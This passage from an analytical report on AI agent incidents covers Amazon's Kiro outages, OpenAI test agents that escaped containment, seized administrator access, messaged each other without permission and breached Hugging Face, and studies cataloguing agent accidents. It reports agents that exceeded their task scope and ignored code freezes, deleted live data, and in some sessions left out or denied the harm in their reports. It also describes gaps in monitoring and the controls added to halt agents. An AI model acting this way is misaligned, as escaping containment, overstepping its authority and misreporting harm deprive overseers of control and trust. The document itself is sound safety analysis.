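If the December interruption was entirely due to user error and a misconfigured role, the case for supporting routines is stronger, because it never depended on the AI model being at fault. By Amazon's own account, access control failed, so the deployment was premature. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that nobody had compared what the role allowed with what the job needed before the agent started. A list of the actions the agent could take would have included deleting the environment.

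Amazon's version would weaken the claim that agents are especially dangerous, but less than the company suggests, because an accident that could happen with any tool may still be more likely with some tools than others. If AWS engineers did 100,000 jobs a year by hand using roles that were too broad, and deleted a live environment in one job out of 50,000, they would cause two accidents a year. If agents with the same roles did so in one job out of 5,000, they would cause 20. An investigator could correctly trace every one of these accidents to a misconfigured role, even though switching to agents had made them ten times as common.

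These numbers are invented. Amazon could make the real comparison, since it presumably knows how many changes its engineers make and could record which ones involved AI. It told the Financial Times that it had not seen evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but gave no rates.

The March count does not settle the question either. If the incident that Amazon acknowledges was one of the four that the Financial Times counted, AI tools were involved in a quarter of them. That is the share to expect if engineers used AI for a quarter of their changes and it made no difference to safety, but also if they used it for a tenth of changes and it tripled the risk, or for half of changes and it cut the risk by two-thirds. Even if the true share of AI-assisted changes were known, four incidents would be too few to choose between these possibilities.

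By the same arithmetic, describing an incident as "involving AI" is weak evidence that AI caused it when nearly everyone at the company uses AI. As adoption rises, more incidents will have an AI tool somewhere in their history, including incidents it had nothing to do with.

### The 80% target

Amazon wanted adoption to rise quickly. It was aiming for 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. In November 2025, a few weeks before the Cost Explorer interruption, a memo steered engineers towards Kiro and announced that Amazon did not plan to support more coding tools from outside companies, as Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) reported. (The company later relented and gave staff access to OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, according to Tangermann, in *Amazon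 Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*.)

A target of this kind could lead to accidents by spreading the use of agents faster than anyone adjusts roles and reviews. The timing fits, but there is no public evidence that the engineers in December chose Kiro because of the target. Organizations learn by using a technology, so weekly practice might also build the know-how that Amazon lacked, but only if the tasks are minor. A target that counts weekly use doesn't ensure this, because drafting a test and changing a live system both count toward it.

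There is better evidence that measuring AI use led employees to use it wastefully. Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that ranked staff by how much they used AI. Some admitted to 404 Media that they had cheated to climb it, one of them after managers complained that the employee used AI too little. Amazon had told staff that their usage would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching it anyway, according to Fortune (2026).

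Amazon closed the leaderboard on May 29, 2026. According to the Miami Herald, the company replaced it with a measure of how much AI-assisted code ships, and Treadwell asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". Counting shipped code discourages pointless tasks, but an engineer can still raise the figure with changes that later break something.

In October, a memo to Amazon's engineers conceded that measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes are "deeply flawed" and could do harm as targets. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), which reproduces the memo, also defends these measures, arguing that they have so far correlated well with results that matter. Both points can be true, since teams that use AI heavily may be more productive on average, while pressure to use it may still push some people into uses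 that nobody has prepared for.

A failed coding project suggests that supervision remained patchy after March. *Amazon's $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI's runaway costs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on the project, which was for Claude and ran 860% over budget. This implies a budget of about $190,000. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the overspending went unnoticed for nearly five months. An automatic spending cap at twice the budget would have saved roughly $1.4 million.

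### Ninety days of extra review

After the March outages, Amazon introduced a "code safety reset" for about 335 of its most critical retail systems, including ordering and payments. For 90 days, engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two reviews before releasing it. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes the rules as a way to add "controlled friction" while the company strengthened its longer-term safeguards.

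Early reports described a different rule. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denies this and says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. The denial is consistent with the 90-day rules if those rules applied to every change to a critical system, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

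A rule based on which system a change affects is also easier to enforce. Deployment software can detect whether a change affects payments, but it may not be able to detect whether the engineer consulted an AI tool beforehand. A rule about AI-assisted changes would depend on engineers reporting their own AI use, and engineers in a hurry would have a reason not to report it.

The value of a second review depends on how independent it is. If each reviewer catches 70% of faults and they work separately, together they catch 91%. If the second reviewer accepts the first's verdict without checking half of the time, they catch about 80%. *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports a warning from Amazon's top security engineer that human approval of AI actions weakens with repetition because people "are not terribly consistent". That warning casts doubt on Amazon's response to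 both episodes, which was to add human reviews. Required reviews also would not have stopped the March 5 change if the engineer could still release it without them.

Amazon does not appear to have published any results from the 90 days, which would have ended in June. A fall in outages alone would not show that the rules worked, because Amazon imposed them after an exceptionally bad week and fewer outages were likely anyway, as with the Air Force's retraining of Predator crews. Friction also discourages people from making changes, so outages per change, compared with the rate for retail systems outside the 335, would be more informative.

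It is also unclear which lasting safeguards followed. Terkowitz declines in the memo to define good engineering practice with AI, arguing that any definition written now would look antiquated within a year and might hold engineers back. That worry is reasonable for methods of instructing an agent or dividing work with it, which change with each model, but it applies much less to the controls that failed in December and March. A role that cannot delete a live environment and a release system that rejects unapproved changes would work with next year's agents as well as this year's. In June, Amazon scientists made the related argument that making agents reliable requires rethinking the software between the model and its tools (Fortune, 2026).

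## OpenAI's test agents and the Hugging Face intrusion, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills left the environment built to contain them and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had a security team, monitoring tools and a written safety framework, so, like Amazon, it had general routines in place. Its staff first saw warning signs in late May. They began shutting the test down on July 19, three days after Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown intruder.

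### From the first warning to the shutdown

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it on August 26.

1. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission and taking part in unauthorized messaging between agents. The people who led the response in July did not grasp how significant the messaging was.
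2. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
3. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the service, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
4. On July 8, agents were back on the internet. They broke into part of Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13.
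5. On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which it had detected and contained itself. It had also gone to the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
6. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
7. On July 19, another alert reached OpenAI at 12:03 UTC. Responders began stopping the test at 17:37.
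8. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had used. The two companies compared notes and realized that they were investigating the same event.
9. On July 21, OpenAI told the public.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models or data.

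The companies' accounts leave some doubt about who discovered what. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI was unaware until Hugging Face's announcement. The technical report helps reconcile these accounts. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about the break-in without suspecting its own agents, and OpenAI's own tools raised the alert on July 19.

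OpenAI had more trouble deciding what to do than detecting the problem. Twenty-two days passed between the June 27 alert and the shutdown. The restart on July 7 is the clearest case of premature deployment, because the evidence against it existed before Hugging Face suffered any harm. Responders knew that agents had taken over a shared service, and OpenAI concedes that nobody had yet understood what this meant for containment. The June decision is harder to judge because a company that runs tests on this scale presumably gets many alerts that come to nothing, and OpenAI has not published how many its staff rightly ignored that month.

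Even on July 19, the response took five and a half hours, during which the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of research models mainly responsible, but they did not know until July 29 that another version was still in use.

### From one incident to tens of thousands

OpenAI published its technical report 37 days after linking its test agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, published an independent assessment the same day, but Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

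The review covered millions of rollouts, each a record of one attempt by a model at a task. At ten minutes each, a person would need more than 90 working years to read a million of them, so OpenAI used AI to search the records. The wider review was still going on in late September, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that it had "not been as fast as we would have liked", according to *Scoop*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026).

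The number of known incidents grew quickly over the summer. Marcus (2026) presented this as a rising toll in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, but the figures are counts of different things.

| Date | Known publicly | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| July 21 | 1 | The Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 28 | 4 accounts, and a few more from other tests | Accounts on other services that agents had used |
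| Late September | Dozens | Incidents disclosed by OpenAI, as Marcus recalls them |
| September 26 | Tens of thousands | Problematic actions under review at OpenAI, at Anthropic and by outside researchers |

The last figure includes failed attempts, and some come from tests in which researchers were trying to provoke bad behavior. Mills's sources said that most were not known to have caused real-world harm. Marcus asks about the rest, which is a fair question while the reviews are unfinished. Far fewer incidents with outside victims have been named. Besides the Hugging Face intrusion, they include 53 images from ChatGPT users that agents posted online and a breach of an Australian government website.

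The total should also be compared with the number of test runs the companies conduct, which Mills puts at hundreds of thousands or more. If 20,000 problematic actions each came from a different run, they would amount to 10% of 200,000 runs but 2% of a million. Anthropic publishes some rates. In one experiment, its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, but the researchers had set tasks it could not solve without escaping, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would try in ordinary work.

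eWeek reported in August 2026 that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed models reaching real organizations during evaluations (*OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*). The companies may all have lacked the same routines, or their models may all have become hard to contain.

### Pauses and new controls

In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The intrusion was only one reason. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had also judged that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the intrusion, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing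 development at that level, and in this case the written routine worked.

The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model had gained limited internet access. It covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

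OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the company's controls among three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. The table combines these controls with changes OpenAI announced in August.

| Control point | In July | Added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agents could reach the internet through an internal service | No live internet access in frontier training |
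| Local knowledge | The test included tasks that no model had ever solved | Training that rewards agents for recognizing broken tasks and stopping |
| Release | Tests resumed two days after responders found a serious compromise | Safety cases; a review before a model moves to the next stage; clearer rules on who approves a restart |
| Supervision | Monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover these tests | Monitoring of all training and tests in which models of at least GPT-5.6 Sol's ability use tools |
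| Stopping | No halt on June 27; five and a half hours' delay on July 19 | A 30-minute limit on deciding; a central halt within 35 seconds |
| Recovery | OpenAI rebuilt a cluster; Hugging Face replaced credentials | Pauses to repair safeguards; a process for incident response and disclosure |

The 35-second halt is the most striking of these, but the time starts only when someone gives the order. OpenAI's August plan aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, it expects them to pause the work. The whole sequence could therefore take

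30 minutes + 30 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 61 minutes,

of which the halt itself is about 1%. That is still far better than five and a half hours, and on July 19 it would have ended the test before the agents reached the research cluster. For one kind of failure, OpenAI has removed the human delay. Training stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

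Stopping a model's output does not undo actions the model has already taken. In July, responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and Hugging Face could not take back data that agents had copied.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Knight Capital's annual certificate shows the danger of relying on a document that nobody has tested. OpenAI partly addresses this by having its strongest models continually try to break the containment, which is closer to the demonstration that a nuclear readiness review requires.

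### Missing routines or uncontainable models?

OpenAI's findings largely support the view that missing routines were to blame. Before July, it had monitors that read an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works), but it did not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

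That calculation is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. Without those improvements, the monitors might have missed the same behavior in July. Alerts also help only if someone acts on them, and the staff who received one on June 27 let the test continue.

OpenAI also found that adding the instructions and software that surround its commercial products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. It had left many of these protections off to measure the models' maximum capabilities, so turning them all on would have partly defeated the test's purpose. Monitoring the test and halting it promptly would not have interfered with that measurement. Even a 100-fold reduction may be too small when a company runs enough tests. If models would otherwise attack something in 5% of 100,000 runs,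 a 100-fold reduction would still leave 50 runs with attacks.

A more ordinary check might have helped too. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their unauthorized messages. An unsolved task was therefore about

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as any other. Removing those tasks, or giving agents an acceptable way to abandon them, would have taken away much of the incentive to cheat. However, hard tasks are also the ones that show how capable a new model is.

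Marcus goes further and argues that the whole problem was foreseeable, citing warnings Marcus had made since 2023. The most specific warning reproduced in the article concerns a malicious software extension that emptied someone's cryptocurrency wallet. That was an attack by an outsider, so the warning is weak evidence that anyone had foreseen agents breaking out of a test.

The rival explanation is that the models were too capable for ordinary containment. OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. After responders rebuilt the service, agents escaped again within about a day of the tests resuming. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying the model had "outsmarted its creators". Some AI executives told Mills they could not anticipate every route a model might find. The September escape also fits this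 explanation, since it came after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls. But OpenAI was still upgrading parts of its research systems in late August, so the escape may reflect unfinished work rather than a failure of the new controls.

These explanations seem to apply to different parts of the accident. Better routines might not have kept the agents contained in May or June, because a company can hardly test for a flaw it doesn't know about. But they could well have prevented the July intrusion, because by then OpenAI knew that the containment had failed at least once. OpenAI would have needed no new technology to halt the test on June 27 and keep it halted until someone understood the agents' behavior. That would not have prevented all outside contact, because agents in an unrelated job had already used other people's Hugging Face credentials on May 26.

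OpenAI's record under the new controls should help settle how much routines can do. If the number of escapes per run stays low as OpenAI trains stronger models, missing routines were probably the main problem. If it rises with each new model despite working monitors and quick halts, capability matters more. OpenAI would have to publish the number of runs as well as the number of escapes to make this comparison possible.

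Experiments could provide an answer sooner. OpenAI could rebuild the July test offline and rerun it with one control added at a time, much as Wang and colleagues did with other incidents. OpenAI's 100-fold figure is a start, but it is preliminary and measures how much certain safeguards change a model's behavior, not whether staff would stop a model that misbehaved anyway. To test the staff, OpenAI could stage an escape without warning the people on call and measure how long they take to stop it.

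## What catalogs of AI agent incidents show

The accidents at SaaStr, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS, Amazon and OpenAI are among the best documented involving AI agents, but they may not be typical. In 2026, four research teams published studies of larger collections, ranging from 62 to 695 incidents. These studies show which failures recur in public reports. One team also rebuilt incidents offline to test what had caused the harm.

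### Harm without an attacker

For their ROGUE-AI project, Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University used AI agents to search the web for incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The agents found 253, checked each against the most detailed source they could open, and verified 244. The researchers kept the 199 that they could recreate without training a model and in which the agent involved chose the action that caused the harm.

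Only 72 of the 199 incidents are cases in which an agent did harm in real use. The rest are attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products (89), AI companies' tests of their own models (28), and reports on attack campaigns (10), rather than accidents. An attacker was involved in 88 of the 89 demonstrations, but 62 of the 72 harmful incidents had no attacker. In those 62, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one.

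| Cause | Meaning | Incidents (of 72) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The agent acted on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | 23 |
| Unchecked authority | It took a high-impact step without the confirmation or limit that a human process would require | 21 |
| Goal overreach | It went beyond the scope of its task | 10 |
| Instruction disregard | It broke an explicit rule, such as a code freeze | 7 |
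| Others | | 11 |

The top two causes account for

(23 + 21) ÷ 72 ≈ 61%

of the incidents. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 incidents, followed by disclosure of data and escapes from containment, with 10 each.

These two causes, wrong target and unchecked authority, resemble two of the six control points. An agent that deletes the wrong database usually lacks local knowledge, and unchecked authority is close to the authority point by definition. The counts probably understate how often controls were missing, because labelers assigned each incident only one cause, the one closest to the agent's decision. For instance, they labeled the DataTalks.Club deletion a wrong target, although nobody had tested the backups. They chose unchecked authority only when no other cause fit.

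Two AI models labeled each incident, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model relabeled the 72 incidents without seeing the earlier answers, it agreed with them on whether an attacker was present in 66 cases, but on the cause in only 55. The absence of attackers is therefore a firmer finding than the 61% figure.

### Rebuilding the Replit deletion

A news report that blames an accident on a shared database contains a causal claim, and ROGUE-AI tests such claims by experiment. For the deletion of SaaStr's data by Replit's agent, the rebuild has five parts:

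- The task is to repair a broken search in a demonstration app.
- The environment is a code repository under a code freeze.
- The hazard is that the app's tests use the live database.
- The action is running the tests, a normal way to check a repair.
- The harm is the loss of 1,206 live records, because the tests recreate the table that holds them.

In the matched control, the tests use a temporary database instead. The hazard's effect, τ, is the difference in harm rate between the two versions. The researchers set the hazard themselves, so differences in staff or workload, which would confound a comparison of real companies, cannot affect the result.

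The harm rates given earlier, 18% to 33% with the hazard and at most 1% without, come from running five current models on 108 such rebuilds. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, for example, did harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and 1 of 549 without, so its τ was about 17.7 percentage points. A program checks the files and records afterwards for harm, because the agents' reports are unreliable. In 77 of 136 harmful sessions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash left the harm out of its final message or denied it.

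Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. This suggests that an agent's surroundings matter more than which model runs it, but the five models are fairly close in ability. Older or weaker models did the reported harm in 23 rebuilds where none of the five had. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions with the hazard on the 63 rebuilds it completed, compared with 15% to 35% for the five models.

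The choice of model also mattered a lot in the Replit rebuild. Wang and colleagues report that the models wiped the live records in about half the sessions. But GPT-5.6-luna wiped them in none of its 60 repeated sessions, GPT-5.6-sol in none of three, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one of three. If all these figures are right, the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, must have wiped the records nearly every time.

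The study reproduced the harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilds, but the five current models did so in only 57. In another 39, the harm occurred only with older or weaker models, or after the researchers gave the agent more time or restored a missing detail. It never occurred in the other 12, which include versions of the deletions at Amazon and DataTalks.Club. Public accounts of those accidents describe the destructive command but little of the session that led up to it, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes them.

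### Confirmation, credentials and warnings

About half of the rebuilds also ran with safeguards taken from the incident reports or the suppliers' fixes. The table totals the results across all five models.

| Safeguard | Harmful sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 | 13% |
| Checks on tools, such as limited credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 | 4% |
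| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | 0% |
| Tracking where the data in an action came from | 0 of 141 | 0% |

The rows cover different rebuilds, some of which include attackers, so small differences between the rows mean little. But written instructions did worst, as they had for Lemkin and Crane.

Confirmation prevented all the harm, but the test conditions were ideal. The simulated user approved only actions that the task had asked for, no matter how many prompts it received. Real users start to ignore repeated prompts. Grigorev let the agent run the command that destroyed DataTalks.Club's platform. The effect on task completion varied by model. GPT-5.6-luna completed 26% of its tasks with confirmation and 40% without any safeguard, while the other four models completed a larger share with confirmation.

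Wang and colleagues recommend keeping the credentials for live systems in an account that the agent cannot use. They count this measure among the checks on tools and give no separate result for it. When they altered some harmful actions so that the checks would no longer recognize them, the models did harm in 98 of 352 sessions (28%). A check that looks for forbidden commands leaves some harmful actions uncovered, as did the rule about git commands that PocketOS's agent quoted. If a credential lacks permission to delete, rewording a command will not get around that limit, but PocketOS had wrongly assumed that its credential lacked this permission.

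The researchers tested warnings on the rebuilds where each model performed worst, doing harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. After every tool output, they added a note stating the hazard and its consequence, for instance that running the tests would wipe the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in one of 40 sessions, and the other models did harm in at most 62%. When the note gave the fact but not the consequence, the models did harm in 58% to 82% of sessions. Repeating the rule in the user's message resulted in harm in 67% to 80% of sessions, and a neutral note of the same length barely changed the rate.

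Warnings probably helped because the agents seldom recognized a hazard on their own. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions by two of the models, the agent had already read output that showed the hazard, but it never identified the danger before acting. However, somebody has to know about a hazard to write a warning, and nobody at PocketOS or DataTalks.Club knew. A company that knows its tests wipe the live database can also give the tests a separate database, which protects the live one whatever the agent reads.

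### Does more autonomy mean more harm?

In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that they disclose. They separate realized harm, which a real party suffered, from harm that someone only showed to be possible. The records include 92 safety failures, which no adversary triggered, and 87 of these led to realized harm. A generative AI system itself took the action in only 38 of the 92. The rest include accidents with autonomous machines and cases in which a person acted on an AI system's output.

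Attackers play a larger role in the registry than in ROGUE-AI. A generative system took the action in 336 of the registry's records, and 81 of those involved realized harm. Of the 81, 44 were attacks in the wild and 34 were safety failures, so attackers were involved in at least 54% of the harmful cases, compared with 14% in ROGUE-AI. The inclusion rules probably explain much of this gap, since ROGUE-AI leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counts attack campaigns separately. The evidence therefore supports the claim that most agent accidents involve no attacker, but not the broader claim that most harm from agents involves no attacker.

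Realized harm occurred in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. The last two columns of the table, calculated from the registry's detailed counts, show why it is misleading to conclude from this difference that harm rises steeply with autonomy.

| Autonomy | Records | With realized harm | Records from real use | Realized harm among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
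| Assistant | 83 | 8% | 8% | 6 of 7 |
| Needs approval | 25 | 8% | 8% | 2 of 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 24% | 31% | 40 of 52 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 54% | 56% | 30 of 33 |

Most records about assistants come from researchers who found a flaw and reported it before it harmed anyone. Most records about fully autonomous systems come from real use, where an event tends to become public because it did harm. The 8% and 54% therefore mainly reflect how each record reached the registry. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted all 487 records to the same mix of sources, the four shares became 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear trend. Autonomy may still be dangerous, but finding out would require knowing how many sessions agents ran at each level of autonomy.

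Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University sorted 695 incidents into 12 types of failure between people and AI systems. They coded 453 incidents as low autonomy, where a person was involved in each step, and 242 as high autonomy. All 12 types occurred at both levels, but not equally often. People could see the failure but had no time to stop it in 54 high-autonomy incidents (22%) and six low-autonomy incidents (1%). Of the 54 cases of unhealthy dependence on the system, 49 were low autonomy.

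This suggests that requiring a person at every step changes which failures occur but does not eliminate them. The evidence is weaker than it appears, though, because the researchers derived their types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. They acknowledge that this partly explains why high-autonomy incidents needed no new type. Many of the low-autonomy incidents also involve chatbots and voice assistants such as Alexa, which are not agents in the same sense as a coding agent with a login.

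The collection omits even some incidents that are in the public databases. The team checked 280 of the 2,775 records that its searches had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. At that rate, it missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the total. However, all 23 fit the existing types.

### Accidents with several causes

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, studied 62 failures of AI agents and assigned their causes to four layers: control of the individual agent, interaction among agents, human supervision, and engineering operations such as release checks and rollback. They found causes in more than one layer in 51 of the failures (82%). Of the 52 failures they attributed mainly to control of the agent, 36 also involved supervision and 43 also involved operations.

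The pattern matches Knight Capital, where all six control points were deficient, and PocketOS, where four companies could each have prevented the loss. But the 82% has the same weakness as finding a missing routine after every accident. Suppose each layer is deficient in 60% of ordinary deployments, independently of the others. The share of deployments with at least two deficient layers is then

1 − 0.4^4 − 4 × 0.6 × 0.4^3 ≈ 82%,

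so a random sample of deployments without accidents would look just as bad.

Telukunta and colleagues examined a separate sample of 35 publicly described deployments that they had not selected for having accidents. All 35 scored in the lowest of five maturity bands. If those scores are right, weak controls are so common that they cannot by themselves explain why some organizations have accidents and others don't. The scores may well be too low, because the researchers treated a lack of public evidence as a lack of capability, and companies rarely publish how they supervise their agents.

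Language models did the initial coding here too, and the choice of model affected which incidents qualified. A second model from another company classified 32 of the 363 candidates differently, and resolving those differences added 13 incidents. The corpus also includes many attacks, so the 82% covers both attacks and accidents.

### What reaches the public record

None of these collections records how much agents were used, so their growth is hard to interpret. In ROGUE-AI, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, a sevenfold increase in the monthly rate, from about 1.1 to 7.7. If use grew 4.6-fold, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for computing capacity, and the press reported the same share of accidents in both years, accidents per unit of use rose by about half. But journalists have probably paid more attention to agents since the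 Replit deletion, and some of the 77 incidents come from companies' own tests, so accidents per unit of use could equally have fallen.

A few sources can also dominate a collection. One independent researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 registry records in which a generative system acted. Excluding the ten largest sources raises the share of those records with realized harm from 24% to 40%. In ROGUE-AI, Anthropic's products and tests feature in 53 incidents and OpenAI's in 50, far more than those of any other company. Wang and colleagues think these counts likely reflect the size and openness of each company's user base, so it would be wrong to read them as a safety ranking.

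Reporting bias also affects which causes appear common. Suppose agents delete 1,000 databases at companies with tested backups and another 1,000 at companies without. A deletion that staff reverse in ten minutes is unlikely to be reported, so perhaps 1% of the first group and 10% of the second become public. A catalog would then contain 110 deletions, 91% of them at companies without tested backups, even though agents made the mistake equally often in both groups. The 91% would still be a reasonable guide to which companies deletions harm.

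Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, analyzed 385 faults from 40 software projects for building or running agents. The leading causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and changes in other software that the projects relied on (22%). Developers find and fix many such faults before they harm anyone outside the project, so they seldom appear in incident catalogs.

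Sometimes the reports blame AI for a human mistake. The television season mentioned earlier is probably an example. On October 14, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) relayed the claim that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The same day, *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (Euronews, 2026) treated AI's role as disputed. Two days later, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human error and a failed backup, and that the show would not air until 2027. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that TV4 also denied that a rogue agent had deleted the footage.

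ROGUE-AI excluded the case for this reason. It was one of two incidents, out of 253, whose sources contradicted the original report. Smaller corrections were needed in 76 records, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. Who deleted the Swedish footage matters less for the question of supporting routines, because a working backup would have saved the season in either case.

### Do the catalogs record readiness?

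Testing whether premature deployment leads to accidents requires knowing which routines an organization had before each accident and whether they worked, but none of the four schemas has a field for this information.

| Catalog | Information closest to readiness | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ROGUE-AI | The cause "unchecked authority" | Any field about the organization |
| Agent Incident Registry | Safeguards mentioned in the source | Safeguards in 390 of 487 records; the agent's tool access in all of them |
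| Carnegie Mellon taxonomy | Autonomy at the time of the failure | Approval requirements, which incident reports rarely document consistently |
| CASE | Failures of supervision and operations | Whether either had worked before the accident |

The "unchecked authority" label comes closest in meaning, but the labelers inferred it from the accident. An agent that makes a harmful payment without confirmation gets the label, while the catalog omits equally unsupervised agents that pay the right amount. CASE has the same problem, because its coders ask which layer, working properly, would have interrupted the failure.

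The registry's field for safeguards is incomplete because the sources often omit this information, so Kumar and colleagues decline to estimate from it how common or effective any safeguard is. Even a complete field would record only that a safeguard existed, not whether it worked. GitLab would have been recorded as having backups in 2017, even though its regular database backups had been failing.

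The Carnegie Mellon team drew its incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Wang and colleagues point out that neither records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it had taken since a person last intervened, whether an approval checkpoint existed, or whether anyone could undo the result. Recording these details would cover much of the agent's authority, its supervision and the options for recovery at the time of the accident, but not what the organization had tested beforehand.

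The schemas also have no field for when the organization gave the agent the authority it misused. Without that date, nobody can use the catalogs to check whether accidents cluster soon after an agent receives authority, as the learning-curve argument predicts, or later, as would be expected if complacency were the cause.

A better record would include the date of that grant, the routine that should have caught the mistake, and the last time anyone had shown that the routine worked. Researchers would also have to collect the same details from similar organizations that had no accident. Some of the information about the accidents is already public, in accounts such as Grigorev's and Crane's.

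## Which preconditions have been shown to reduce accidents

To learn which preparations work, researchers have to compare organizations that adopted the same technology but prepared for it differently. Incident catalogs don't allow this because they leave out organizations that had no accident. One of the best comparisons comes from heart surgery.

### Sixteen hospitals and one new operation

In a conventional heart operation, the surgeon opens the breastbone and can see and touch the heart. In the 1990s, some hospitals began to operate through a small opening between the ribs. The surgeon could see much less and had to rely on teammates, such as an anesthesiologist who used ultrasound to track a balloon blocking the main artery. Team members who had mostly waited for the surgeon's instructions now had information the surgeon lacked.

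Edmondson, Bohmer and Pisano (2001), in *Disrupted Routines*, studied 16 hospitals that adopted the operation. All had top-tier heart surgery departments with excellent results, so it is less likely that the successful ones were simply better hospitals. The researchers judged success by how far each hospital went on to use the operation, and looked for differences in how the teams had learned it. Edmondson and colleagues describe four steps:

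- Enrollment: choosing the team and motivating its members.
- Preparation: practice sessions before the first patient.
- Trials: early operations in which the team tried out new ways of working together.
- Reflection: discussing how the operations had gone and changing the procedure.

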